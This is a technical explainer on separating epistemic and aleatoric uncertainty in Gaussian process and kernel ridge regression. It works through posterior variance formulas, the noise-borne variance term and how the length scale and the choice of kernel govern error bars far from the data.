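# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in kernel regression, and when to trust a model outside its training data

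## Kernel regression and the two kinds of uncertainty

Kernel regression is a family of methods for estimating an unknown function from measurements of it. Regression means predicting a continuous quantity, such as a temperature or the torque at a robot's joint, from one or more inputs. Kernel methods assume that nearby inputs have related outputs, and express this assumption in a formula called the kernel. The best-known of these methods, Gaussian process regression, returns a prediction for any input, along with a variance that is meant to indicate how far off the prediction may be.

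*Gaussian Process Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, fits a Gaussian process to noisy measurements of the function sin(x) + ½ sin(4x). The measurements are taken at 50 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 5, and the random noise added to each has a standard deviation of 0.25. Between 0 and 5, the fitted curve nearly matches the true one. The formulas would still return a prediction and a variance for an input of 9, although the nearest measurement is four units away.

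Predicting a measurement at 9 is hard for two reasons. Noise makes measurements at the same input vary, and the data contain almost no evidence about the function at 9. The noise causes aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the function exactly. The lack of evidence causes epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function itself. Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce.

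*Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Even the best model of a coin flip can give only probabilities for heads and tails, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. A person who speaks no Swahili may also put even odds on whether *kichwa* means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it. When a function has been measured at only a few points, there is epistemic uncertainty about its values between them, and one more measurement there narrows the range of plausible values. Repeated measurements at any single input keep scattering however many one takes, and that uncertainty is aleatoric.

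### Kernels

A kernel k(x, x') gives the assumed covariance between the function's values at two inputs x and x'. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x') = s² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where d is the distance between x and x'. The signal variance s² is the variance of the function's value at an input before any data are seen. The length scale ℓ is the distance over which the kernel treats function values as strongly related: the correlation is 0.61 between values one length scale apart and about 0.01 between values three length scales apart. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Covariance Functions*, a chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give a more visual meaning to ℓ. A random function of one variable with this kernel crosses zero on its way up once every 2πℓ units on average. The fit in the example has a length scale of 0.299, which makes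 one such crossing about every 1.9 units.

Texts define the length scale differently, so a value copied from one to another can be wrong by a constant factor. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write the exponent as −d²/γ², so their bandwidth γ equals √2 times ℓ.

Functions with the squared-exponential kernel have derivatives of every order. The statistician Michael Stein objected in 1999 that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes, as Rasmussen and Williams report, and recommended the Matérn family instead. That family has an extra parameter ν for smoothness, and its most used members have short formulas:

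- ν = 1/2: s² exp(−d/ℓ)
- ν = 3/2: s² (1 + √3 d/ℓ) exp(−√3 d/ℓ)
- ν = 5/2: s² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/(3ℓ²)) exp(−√5 d/ℓ)

When ν = 1/2, the function is continuous but too jagged to have a slope. It has one derivative when ν = 3/2 and two when ν = 5/2. As ν approaches infinity, the formula becomes the squared-exponential kernel. Rasmussen and Williams think it is very hard to tell ν = 7/2 from anything smoother when the data are finite and noisy. Modellers therefore often choose the smoothness for reasons other than the data.

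The Gram matrix K is the n × n table of kernel values for every pair of n training inputs. A function k of two inputs can serve as a kernel only if the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is zero or more for any weights c₁, …, cₙ. The sum cannot be negative because it is the variance that the kernel assigns to a weighted combination of function values.

### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel specify it completely. Gramacy's chapter *Gaussian Process Regression*, in the textbook *Surrogates*, shows how to sample such functions with a few lines of code. The code computes the Gram matrix of 100 inputs between 0 and 10, draws a random vector from the Gaussian distribution with this matrix as its covariance, and connects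 the resulting points to form a smooth curve. Each new draw gives a different curve with the same typical height and about the same number of bumps.

Those curves come from the prior, the distribution before any data. Regression identifies which of them could have produced the measurements. The algebra of Gaussian distributions gives the answer directly, for both noise-free and noisy data. In the noise-free case, one can picture this as drawing curves endlessly and discarding all that miss the data points. *Regression*, another chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's book, describes this procedure but rejects it as a practical way to compute the answer.

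Let each observation be yᵢ = f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the noise variance. Write y for the list of observations, I for the identity matrix, and kₓ for the list of covariances between the function's value at a new input x and its values at the n training inputs. With a zero prior mean, the value f(x) given the data is Gaussian, with posterior mean

m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

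and posterior variance

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations. The factor kₓ gives more influence to training inputs that the kernel relates closely to x. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap, since two measurements taken close together provide less information than two taken far apart, and it shrinks the fit to account for noise. The fitted values at the training inputs can be found by writing the observations as a combination of the eigenvectors of K and multiplying each component by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Slowly varying eigenvectors usually have large eigenvalues, so their components barely change, while rapidly varying ones usually have small eigenvalues, so their components mostly disappear.

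In the posterior variance, the term k(x, x) is the prior variance, which equals s² for the kernels above. The second term is the amount by which the data reduce it. For a single observation with s² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the posterior mean at that input is 0.8 times the observed value, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. The formula for v(x) does not contain the observed values y, so with the kernel and the noise variance fixed, the variance depends only on where the measurements lie. A surprising measurement reduces it as much as an expected one at the same input, and an extra measurement can never increase it.

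The observations do enter indirectly, through the hyperparameters ℓ, s² and σ². Users rarely know these values and usually estimate them by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density of the observed data given the hyperparameters, averaged over all functions. In the worked example, with s² fixed at 1, this gives a noise standard deviation of 0.24, close to the true 0.25.

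The predictive variance, which is the variance of a new observation at x, is v(x) + σ². *Gaussian Process Inference* labels v(x), the variance of f(x), epistemic and σ², the variance of the noise around it, aleatoric. The chapter also criticizes many papers for printing error bars without stating which of the two they show. The omission matters a good deal in the example because the share of noise changes with x. In the middle of the training range, v(x) is roughly 0.02 and the noise variance is 0.058, so about three quarters of the predictive variance is noise. At x = 9, the kernel's covariance with even the nearest training point is around 10⁻³⁹, so the correction term vanishes, v(x) returns to its prior value of 1, and noise makes up only about a twentieth of the total.

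The mean also returns to its prior value of zero. The true function is about −0.08 at 9, so the prediction there is nearly right by luck. At 8 the model returns the same mean of 0 and variance of 1, but the true value is about 1.27.

### Kernel ridge regression

Much of machine learning uses kernels without any probability distribution over functions. Kernel ridge regression treats f as fixed but unknown and looks for the function that minimises

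Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖².

The sum measures how well f fits the data. The RKHS norm, ‖f‖, measures how complex f is under a given kernel. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that the kernel generates. The ridge parameter λ is a positive number that sets how strongly complexity is penalized.

The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer is always a weighted sum of n kernel functions, one centred on each training input. Any component of f orthogonal to those n functions leaves the values at the training inputs unchanged and only adds to the norm, so the best f has no such component. Solving for the n weights gives

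f̂(x) = kₓᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

which is the posterior mean m(x) with λ in the place of σ². When the ridge parameter equals the noise variance, the two methods make identical predictions everywhere, at 9 as well as at 3. Kanagawa and colleagues credit the equivalence to work by George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba in 1970. They average the squared errors instead of summing them, so in their notation the condition reads λ = σ²/n.

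Kernel ridge regression matches only the GP's mean. It does not treat the function as random, and its output is a single curve without error bars. Borrowing the GP formula for v(x) only partly fixes this, because the ridge fit does not determine the scale of the variance. Multiplying both s² and σ² by 100 leaves the GP's mean unchanged but makes v(x) 100 times larger. The mean prediction depends only on the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, so tuning the ridge parameter for accurate predictions cannot determine how wide the error bars should be.

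### Where the two terms come from

Prediction with Gaussian processes is much older than machine learning. The historical notes in *Regression* go back to the Danish astronomer T. N. Thiele in 1880 and to Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s. In geostatistics, the statistics of ore bodies and other spatial data, the method is called kriging. Gramacy traces the term to Georges Matheron's work of 1963. Matheron named the method after the South African mining engineer D. G. Krige.

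Geostatisticians met the problem of two mixed uncertainties early, as the nugget effect. Their basic tool is the semivariogram, which plots half the average squared difference between two samples against the distance h between them. The graph should start at zero, since a sample does not differ from itself, but with real data it often seems to start higher. Clark explains in *Statistics or geostatistics?* that the term "nugget effect" arose for this apparent jump. In Gaussian process notation, the curve for h above zero is σ² + s² − k(h), where k(h) is the kernel at distance h and s² = k(0), and the jump is the noise variance σ².

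The cause of the jump is less clear. Lecture notes by Putti (2003) list measurement error and real variation at a scale finer than the sample spacing, and a single fitted number covers both. In Clark's data, miners recorded the thickness of a mineral vein to the nearest inch, at first every 5 feet. A jump in such data could come from careless measuring, which would count as aleatoric, or from a vein that swells and thins within 5 feet, which closer sampling could map.

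Structural engineers, who estimate the chance that a building or bridge will fail, gave the distinction a practical definition. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends on the model in use. Engineers in the field still use the distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two kinds often coexist and interact in engineering applications.

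In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) applied the terms to neural networks that label each pixel of an image or estimate its depth. They defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, which can vary with the input, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman later surveyed the field and divided epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which is about which function in a chosen class is best and shrinks as data accumulate, and model uncertainty, which is about whether that class was the right choice. They also concede to sceptics of the distinction that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide at once. But it matters to someone who can decline to answer, wait, or collect more data.

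Researchers agree on the formula for a GP's v(x) but disagree about what it means at an input such as 9. On the Bayesian view, v(x) measures belief, as the variance that anyone who accepts the prior should assign to f(x) after seeing the data. Kernel theorists who treat the function as fixed use the same formula to derive a worst-case bound, which is the largest error the prediction can make over a class of functions of limited complexity. A more sceptical view is that v(x) far from the data mostly reflects the modeller's choice of kernel, because there are no observations there to correct it. Other critics think the epistemic part mixes several kinds of ignorance, some of which more data would not remove, and want to divide it further before anyone relies on it.

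## The case for reading the split from the predictive covariance

On the Bayesian view, a Gaussian process model already divides uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The process assigns probabilities to functions, and the noise model assigns probabilities to measurements of a given function. Together they determine the variance of the next measurement and how much of it comes from each source, so a modeller who has chosen a kernel and a noise variance has no further choice to make about the split.

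### The law of total variance

Let Y be a new measurement at x. Given the data, the law of total variance breaks up its variance as

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | f)] + Var(E[Y | f]).

The first term on the right is the variance that Y would still have if we knew f, averaged over the functions that remain plausible. That variance is the noise variance σ² for every such function, so the average is also σ². In the last term, E[Y | f] is f(x) because the noise averages to zero, and the variance of f(x) given the data is v(x). The predictive variance is therefore v(x) + σ². There is no cross term because the noise in a new measurement is independent of the function.

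The formula for v(x) comes from a search for the best weighted sum of the observations. Suppose we predict f(x) by aᵀy, where a is a list of n weights. Under the prior, the expected squared error is

k(x, x) − 2aᵀkₓ + aᵀ(K + σ²I)a,

because K + σ²I is the covariance matrix of the observations. The error is smallest when a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ. These weights turn aᵀy into the posterior mean m(x), and the expected squared error into the formula from the previous section, v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ. With Gaussian variables no other predictor, linear or not, has a smaller expected squared error.

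*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) interprets v(x) as an average-case error. If functions were drawn from the prior, the squared error at x would average v(x), whether x lay among the measurements or far outside them. A single function provides little evidence for or against such an average. In the sine-curve example, the errors at 8 and 9 are very different, but both are unremarkable for a Gaussian variable with variance 1.

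The law is a standard tool of sensitivity analysis, which divides the variance of an output among its causes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising its use for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in machine learning in 2018. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) illustrate the benefit with a function of two inputs, fitted to 50 samples whose noise varies across the input space. A map of the total predictive variance shows where it is high, but not whether more samples would help there. Separate maps of the epistemic and aleatoric parts make this clear.

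The split is less useful when the noise variance is the same everywhere. Differences in the total between inputs then come entirely from the epistemic part, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) notes for a neural network with constant noise. The total peaks at the same inputs as v(x), so the split mainly shows how much the total could still fall with more data.

### One observation, then ten

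A model with a single measurement is small enough to work by hand. Let s² = 1, σ² = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, with the measurement at 0. The matrix K + σ²I is then just the number 1.1, the covariance kₓ is exp(−x²/2), and

v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²)/1.1.

At the measured input, the epistemic variance v(0) is 0.091 and the predictive variance is 0.191, so a little under half of the predictive variance is epistemic. Two units away, v(2) is 0.983 and the predictive variance is 1.083, of which 91% is epistemic. With a shorter length scale, v would reach 0.983 closer to the measurement.

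Now suppose that someone measures n times at 0. For learning about f(0), the n measurements are worth as much as one measurement with noise variance 0.1/n, so

v(0) = 0.1/(n + 0.1).

Ten measurements reduce v(0) to 0.0099, and a hundred reduce it to 0.0010. The next measurement at 0 still has a noise variance of 0.1, however many came before it, so the predictive variance falls from 0.191 to 0.110 after ten measurements and can never fall below 0.1.

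Repeating the measurement at 0 barely improves the prediction at 2. Infinitely many repeats would lower v(2) only from 0.9833 to 0.9817, while one measurement at 2 would lower it to 0.091.

### Errors that predictions share

The epistemic and aleatoric components of the error behave differently once there are two predictions, so separating them is more than bookkeeping. From a single new measurement, we observe only their sum, which has variance v(x) + σ².

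The posterior covariance between the function's values at x and x' is

c(x, x') = k(x, x') − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ',

which equals v(x) when the two inputs coincide. Noise, as *Regression* points out, belongs to the individual measurement and not to the input. Two measurements at the same x have the same function value but separate noise. If C is the table of posterior covariances for a set of inputs, the covariance matrix of new measurements there is C + σ²I. The noise variance appears only on the diagonal, while the epistemic part also fills the entries off it.

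The error in predicting the average of N new measurements therefore has a variance equal to the mean of all the entries of C, plus σ²/N. In the example, averaging a hundred new measurements at 2 cuts the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves the epistemic variance at 0.983, for a total of 0.984. Dividing the single-measurement variance of 1.083 by a hundred, as if the errors were independent, would give 0.011, which is about 91 times too small.

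Predictions at neighbouring inputs also share most of their error. The function's values at 2 and 2.5 have a posterior correlation of 0.89, and their mean has a variance of 0.93, compared with 0.50 if they were independent. But errors are shared only as far as the kernel's correlations extend. The values at 2 and −2 have a covariance of −0.016, so averaging those two predictions removes about half of the epistemic variance, just as it would with noise. The covariance is slightly negative because, as *Regression* explains for noise-free data, a smooth function that runs below the predicted curve on one side of a data point tends to run above it on the other. An average over a region much wider than the length scale can therefore be quite certain even when every prediction in it is poor.

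The same contrast exists outside regression. A fair coin and a coin equally likely to have two heads or two tails both land heads with probability one half on the first toss. But two tosses of the fair coin agree only half the time, while two tosses of the other always agree. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies this difference to classifiers. When the uncertainty is irreducible, the joint probability of several outcomes is the product of their separate probabilities. When it comes from insufficient data, the outcomes depend on each other, and a classifier that outputs only one probability at a time cannot represent that dependence.

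For two new measurements at the same input, the covariance is v(x). Their correlation is v(x)/(v(x) + σ²), which is the epistemic share of the predictive variance. In the example, it is 0.48 at x = 0 and 0.91 at x = 2. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result without a prior over functions. The method trains a network on two independent measurements at each input. The network predicts the first measurement, then predicts the second with the first as an extra input. A confident network makes the same prediction both times, so a change in the prediction is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

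If the network's joint predictions are well calibrated, the covariance between its two predicted measurements equals the variance of the true mean among the inputs that the network does not distinguish. The measurements must be separate, because if the same one is used twice, the covariance becomes the total variance and the epistemic and aleatoric parts can no longer be separated. The theorem supports the idea that shared error is the mark of epistemic uncertainty, but it applies to fewer inputs than v(x). Calibration is an average over the distribution that produced the data, so the theorem guarantees nothing at an input that distribution never produces.

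### Noise inside the epistemic part

In a Bayesian linear model, the epistemic uncertainty depends on the noise variance σ² through the posterior variances of the weights, which depend on how noisy the training data were. Nemani and colleagues write of this model, their simplest case, that the noise variance "has nothing to do with the epistemic uncertainty", but their formula for the epistemic part leaves out σ² only as an explicit term and still contains those posterior variances. Similarly, in the one-observation example, raising σ² from 0.1 to 1 raises v(0) from 0.091 to 0.5.

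Faulwasser and Molodchyk (2023), in *Wiener Chaos in Kernel Regression*, therefore asked how much of v(x) comes from noise in the training data. The answer is already present in the expected squared error above, if one multiplies out its last term. With a = (K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ,

v(x) = [k(x, x) − 2aᵀkₓ + aᵀKa] + σ²aᵀa.

The bracket is the expected squared error that the same weights would give if the observations had no noise. The term σ²aᵀa is the variance that observation noise adds to the prediction through the weights. The table gives both terms for the example, with one measurement at 0 and with ten.

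| Measurements at 0 | Distance from 0 | v(x) | Bracket | Noise-borne term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0909 | 0.0083 | 0.0826 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6656 | 0.6352 | 0.0304 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9833 | 0.9818 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6358 | 0.6322 | 0.0036 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.9819 | 0.9817 | 0.0002 |

At the measured input, nearly all the epistemic variance comes from noise, and repeating the measurement removes most of it. At a distance of 2, nearly all of it comes from the lack of measurements there. Faulwasser and Molodchyk prove that N repeated measurements at an input reduce the part due to noise there to at most σ²/N. The value in the last column, 0.0098, is within the bound of 0.01.

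Their experiments suggested that the noise-borne term never exceeds v(x), but they did not prove it. Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024) did so a year later in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*. They showed that the bracket equals v(x) minus the noise-borne term and is positive wherever the prior variance is not zero.

The two parts are not fully separate, because the weights in the bracket also depend on σ². Without noise, one measurement at 0 would determine f(0) exactly, and v(0) would be zero. With σ² = 0.1, the bracket at 0 is 0.0083, because the model allows for noise by shrinking the observation to 1/1.1 of its value, which introduces an error of its own. This error is small here but can dominate. If σ² is 10, v(0) is 0.909, while the noise-borne term is still 0.083. The model gives such an unreliable measurement very little weight, so little of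 its noise reaches the estimate and nearly all of v(0) is in the bracket. Faulwasser and Molodchyk associate the bracket with insufficient exploration, which fits well when the noise is modest. With very noisy data, the bracket can be large even at an input that has been measured.

### The derivation by polynomial chaos

Faulwasser and Molodchyk reached σ²aᵀa by a longer route, through the polynomial chaos expansion that Norbert Wiener introduced in 1938. The expansion expresses a random variable of finite variance as a sum of polynomials in a simpler random variable ξ. The first polynomial is the constant 1, and the others are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first coefficient is therefore the variable's mean, and the squares of the remaining coefficients add up to its variance. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ² needs only two terms, 0 + σξ, where ξ is a standard Gaussian.

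The derivation starts from kernel ridge regression in the form f(x) = wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is a list of features whose inner products give the kernel and w is a list of coefficients to fit. The actual noise values are unknown, so they cannot be subtracted from the observations before fitting. Faulwasser and Molodchyk instead subtract the random variable that describes the noise and minimise the expected loss, which makes the fitted coefficients random too.

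Expanding them in the same polynomials, one for each of the n measurements plus the constant, breaks the problem into n + 1 ordinary ridge regressions with the same matrix K + σ²I. One fits the observations minus the mean of the noise and returns the usual prediction m(x). Each of the others fits a data set in which every label is zero except one, which is −σ. Its prediction at x is −σ times the weight that a gives to that measurement. The squares of these n predictions add up to σ²aᵀa. The one-observation example has a single extra regression, with the label −0.316. Its prediction at 0 is −0.287, whose square is the 0.083 in the table.

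The expansion isn't needed to compute the variance alone. Faulwasser and Molodchyk observe that the result amounts to passing the noise through the linear formula for m(x). The expansion is more useful when the noise is not Gaussian. Any noise with finite variance has an exact two-term expansion if ξ is the noise shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance due to noise is then still σ²aᵀa, and sampling ξ also gives the shape of the distribution.

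With non-Gaussian noise, the rest of v(x) is still part of an expected squared error, because the calculation used only variances and covariances. But v(x) is no longer the exact posterior variance, which can then depend on the observed values.

### A dynamic system

Faulwasser and Molodchyk's numerical example is a discrete-time system. From state x, the next state is 0.01x³ − 0.2x² + 0.2x plus noise with variance 1, and the regression must recover this function from noisy samples. The kernel is squared-exponential with a signal standard deviation of 4.21 and a length scale of 3.59, which an earlier study found by maximising the marginal likelihood. They take 1, 5 or 25 samples at each of two, three or five evenly spaced states between −5 and 5.

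With only two locations, extra samples shrink the band due to noise around the prediction but barely change the band for v(x). For the example's settings, the formulas give these changes at x = 0, midway between the two locations, when the samples at each increase from 1 to 25: the term due to noise falls from 0.25 to 0.01, while v(0) falls only from 12.99 to 12.74.

With five locations, the spacing is 2.5, which is less than the length scale, and the two bands nearly coincide. The sampled states now include x = 0. With one sample per location, v(0) is 0.62, of which 0.53 comes from noise. Taking 25 samples per location does help here, reducing v(0) to 0.04. The predictive variance stays above 1 throughout, because every new transition of the system has its own noise. Someone who saw only the predictive variance could easily conclude that the extra samples had achieved little.

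They then replace the Gaussian noise with gamma-distributed noise, which has mean 0.5 and variance 1 but is strongly skewed, with many values near zero and a few large ones. They draw 5,000 predicted functions, and the predictions at x = 0 form an asymmetric histogram, whereas the GP would give a symmetric bell curve. The histogram's width is not a full error bar, because it reflects only the noise in the data and leaves out the uncertainty about parts of the function that no sample covers.

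*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) extends the split to noise that is correlated between measurements. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, aᵀΣa replaces σ²aᵀa. The paper also plots v(x) beside the noise term for one data set. v(x) is large and the noise term comparatively small in unexplored regions, and the two are closer in value where the samples are dense.

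### What the split assumes

The aleatoric label is correct only if measurements at the same input vary. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to computer simulations to approximate their output with less computation. The simulations are deterministic, so the same input and settings always give the same output. The fitted noise variance is still not zero, because the Gaussian process cannot reproduce every detail of the simulated field. The paper therefore calls this variance model discrepancy and does not interpret it as randomness. The split is computed as before, but the σ² term now measures error that a better model could remove.

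The split also depends on the noise being independent between measurements. If a sensor reads too high by the same unknown amount every time, averaging its measurements does not remove the error, and a model whose only noise term is σ²I will treat it as part of the function.

Variance can also be too crude a summary. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) objects that the total-variance split, though exact, uses only second moments. Two hypotheses might predict the same mean but disagree about whether the outcomes have one peak or two, and the variance of their means would still be zero. If we measure uncertainty by entropy instead, the epistemic part is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown function, which is how much we would learn about one from the other. For a GP with known Gaussian noise this is ½ ln(1 + v(x)/σ²), or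 0.32 at 0 and 1.19 at 2 in the one-observation example. It depends only on v(x) and σ², so the objection matters little for that model, but it does apply when outcomes have several peaks.

The most demanding assumptions are that the kernel is correct and the hyperparameters are known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the GP split only in principle, for a model whose hyperparameters are all fixed, and add that estimating them is not easy. When several settings remain plausible, the law of total variance adds another term, the variance of m(x) across those settings. Software that uses a single best estimate leaves this term out.

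A wrong kernel does not damage the two parts of v(x) equally. For one fixed function, the expected squared error over fresh draws of the training noise is

(f(x) − Σᵢ aᵢf(xᵢ))² + σ²aᵀa.

The noise-borne term is correct here for any function, provided σ² is right. The bracket in v(x) replaces the squared difference with its average over functions drawn from the prior, so its accuracy depends on the kernel. Teutsch and colleagues name a misspecified kernel as a limitation of their own results. At a distance of 2 from the single measurement, the bracket contributes 0.982 of the 0.983 epistemic variance, so almost all of it depends on having chosen the right kernel and length scale.

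## How the length scale sets the growth of uncertainty away from data

For a single measurement, one formula contains the whole effect of the length scale. The previous section used it with a length scale of 1. In general, if the measurement lies at distance d from the input of interest, the two function values have a covariance of s² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), and the posterior variance is

v(d) = s² − s⁴ exp(−d²/ℓ²)/(s² + σ²).

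The curve v(d) depends on distance only through the ratio d/ℓ, so tripling the length scale ℓ makes it three times as wide without changing its height. The table gives v(d) for s² = 1 and σ² = 0.1.

| Distance d | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
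| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance reaches half its prior value at 0.77 length scales from the data and 95% of it at 1.7. These three length scales therefore give very different variances for an input 3 units away, but the same variance for one 30 units away.

The length scale sets the distance over which the variance rises, and the signal variance s² sets the level it reaches. Raising s² from 1 to 4 makes v level off at 4, but v(0) only goes from 0.091 to 0.098, because noise limits what we know close to the measurement. A badly wrong s² can therefore do little harm near the data but a lot of harm away from them. Gramacy's *Gaussian Process Regression* has an example with eight noise-free values of 5 sin(x), fitted with s² = 1. The mean follows the true curve almost perfectly, but at the edges of the plot, half a unit past the data, the true curve is well outside the 90% error bars.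 Estimating s from the data gives about 2.7, which makes the bars about 2.7 times as wide.

### The mean, the edge and the gaps

The prediction returns to the prior mean over the same distance. With a prior mean of zero and a measured value y,

m(d) = y s² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))/(s² + σ²).

In the example, the prediction is 55% of y at one length scale from the measurement, 12% at two and 1% at three. The variance v returns to its prior value a little faster than the prediction decays, because v depends on the square of the correlation. At two length scales, v is already back to 98% of its prior value, but the measurement still visibly shifts the prediction.

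Extra measurements further back barely delay this growth. With ℓ = 1, adding measurements at −1 and −2 to the one at 0 provides some information about the function's slope, but lowers v(1) only from 0.67 to 0.61 and v(2) from 0.983 to 0.977. In the sine-curve example, where the length scale is only 0.299, the variance one unit past the last measurement is already within 0.1% of its prior value.

Gaps inside the data behave much like the outside once they are wide enough. Halfway between two measurements a distance g apart, with the same s² and σ²,

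v = 1 − 2 exp(−g²/(4ℓ²))/(1.1 + exp(−g²/(2ℓ²))).

In the middle of the gap, v is 0.09 for a gap of one length scale, 0.40 for two, 0.81 for three and 0.97 for four. Having data on both sides reduces the uncertainty. The middle of a gap of two length scales is one length scale from the nearest measurement, and at that distance beyond the edge of the data v would be 0.67. This benefit is mostly gone when the gap reaches four length scales. Error bars drawn around such a fit narrow at each data point and widen in between, a shape that Gramacy compares to a football or a sausage.

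An input's distance from the nearest training points, measured in length scales, matters more than whether it falls within the range of the data. With ℓ = 3, the same two measurements give a variance of 0.15 instead of 0.97 in the middle of a gap 4 units wide.

### What other kernels do far from data

Levelling off at s² is a property of the squared-exponential kernel and its relatives. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, holds that the choice of kernel determines almost all of the ways in which a GP generalises, and notes that two software packages for GPs deliberately provide no default. For one measurement at a, any kernel gives

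v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, a)²/(k(a, a) + σ²),

so the behaviour far away depends on how the prior variance k(x, x) changes with x and on whether the covariance with the data dies out.

For the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, v levels off at s² far from the data, because k(x, x) is s² everywhere and the covariance with the data falls to zero. In the example, the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 gives v(d) = 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ)/1.1, which rises steeply near the measurement. At a tenth of a length scale from the measurement, v is 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the squared-exponential kernel. The two are equal at two length scales.

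Rasmussen and Williams describe piecewise polynomial kernels, which make the covariance exactly zero beyond a cut-off distance, so v equals s² everywhere farther than that from the data. They also describe the rational quadratic kernel, s²(1 + d²/(2αℓ²))^(−α), which mixes squared-exponential kernels with many different length scales. Some of those length scales are long, so v approaches s² slowly. With α = 1/2, it reaches 99% of s² at a distance of 10ℓ from the data.

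**Linear.** The kernel b₀ + b₁xx' describes straight lines f(x) = b + wx with an uncertain intercept and slope. Given the data,

v(x) = Var(b) + 2x Cov(b, w) + x² Var(w),

and far away the last term dominates, so v grows with the square of distance. More data anywhere on the line reduce Var(w) and with it the variance at every distant input, whereas a squared-exponential model learns nothing about distant inputs from local data. Polynomial kernels grow faster still. Rasmussen and Williams call them a rather strange choice for regression for this reason.

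This growth causes trouble in Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best setting of an expensive system by fitting a GP to the trials so far and using its mean and variance to choose the next one. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) prove in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that, with a linear model, a method that favours a high mean and a high variance, as most do, always places the next trial on the boundary of the search space. In two of their tests, with 124 and 388 inputs, the method using an ordinary linear kernel chose points with every input at its limit.

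**Brownian motion.** The kernel s² min(x, x'), for positive inputs, describes a path that takes independent random steps. Beyond the last measurement, at a, the value f(a + d) is f(a) plus a new step of variance s²d that the data say nothing about. Hence

v(a + d) = v(a) + s²d,

which grows linearly and without limit. There is no length scale here, and s² is now the rate of growth. The mean stays at its last fitted value.

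**Integrated Brownian motion.** If the slope of f follows Brownian motion instead, the posterior mean is a cubic spline. Past the last measurement, f(a + d) is the sum of f(a), d times the slope at a, and the accumulated effect of later changes in slope, which has variance s²d³/3. Uncertainty about the slope at a adds a term in d², as in the linear case, but the cubic term is larger at large distances, so doubling the distance there multiplies v by about eight.

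**Periodic.** The kernel s² exp(−2 sin²(πd/p)/ℓ²) describes functions that repeat exactly with period p. For one measurement,

v(d) = s² − s⁴ exp(−4 sin²(πd/p)/ℓ²)/(s² + σ²).

In the running example with ℓ = 1, v rises to 0.98 half a period away from the data and returns to 0.09 after any whole number of periods, whether one or a thousand. A model of this kind, fitted to a month of tides, would give next century's tides the same error bars as next week's.

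| Kernel | v far from data | Mean far from data |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential, Matérn | levels off at s² | returns to the prior mean |
| Linear | grows with d² | continues the fitted line |
| Brownian motion | grows with d | stays at the last fitted value |
| Integrated Brownian motion | grows with d³ | continues with the last slope |
| Periodic | repeats every period | repeats every period |

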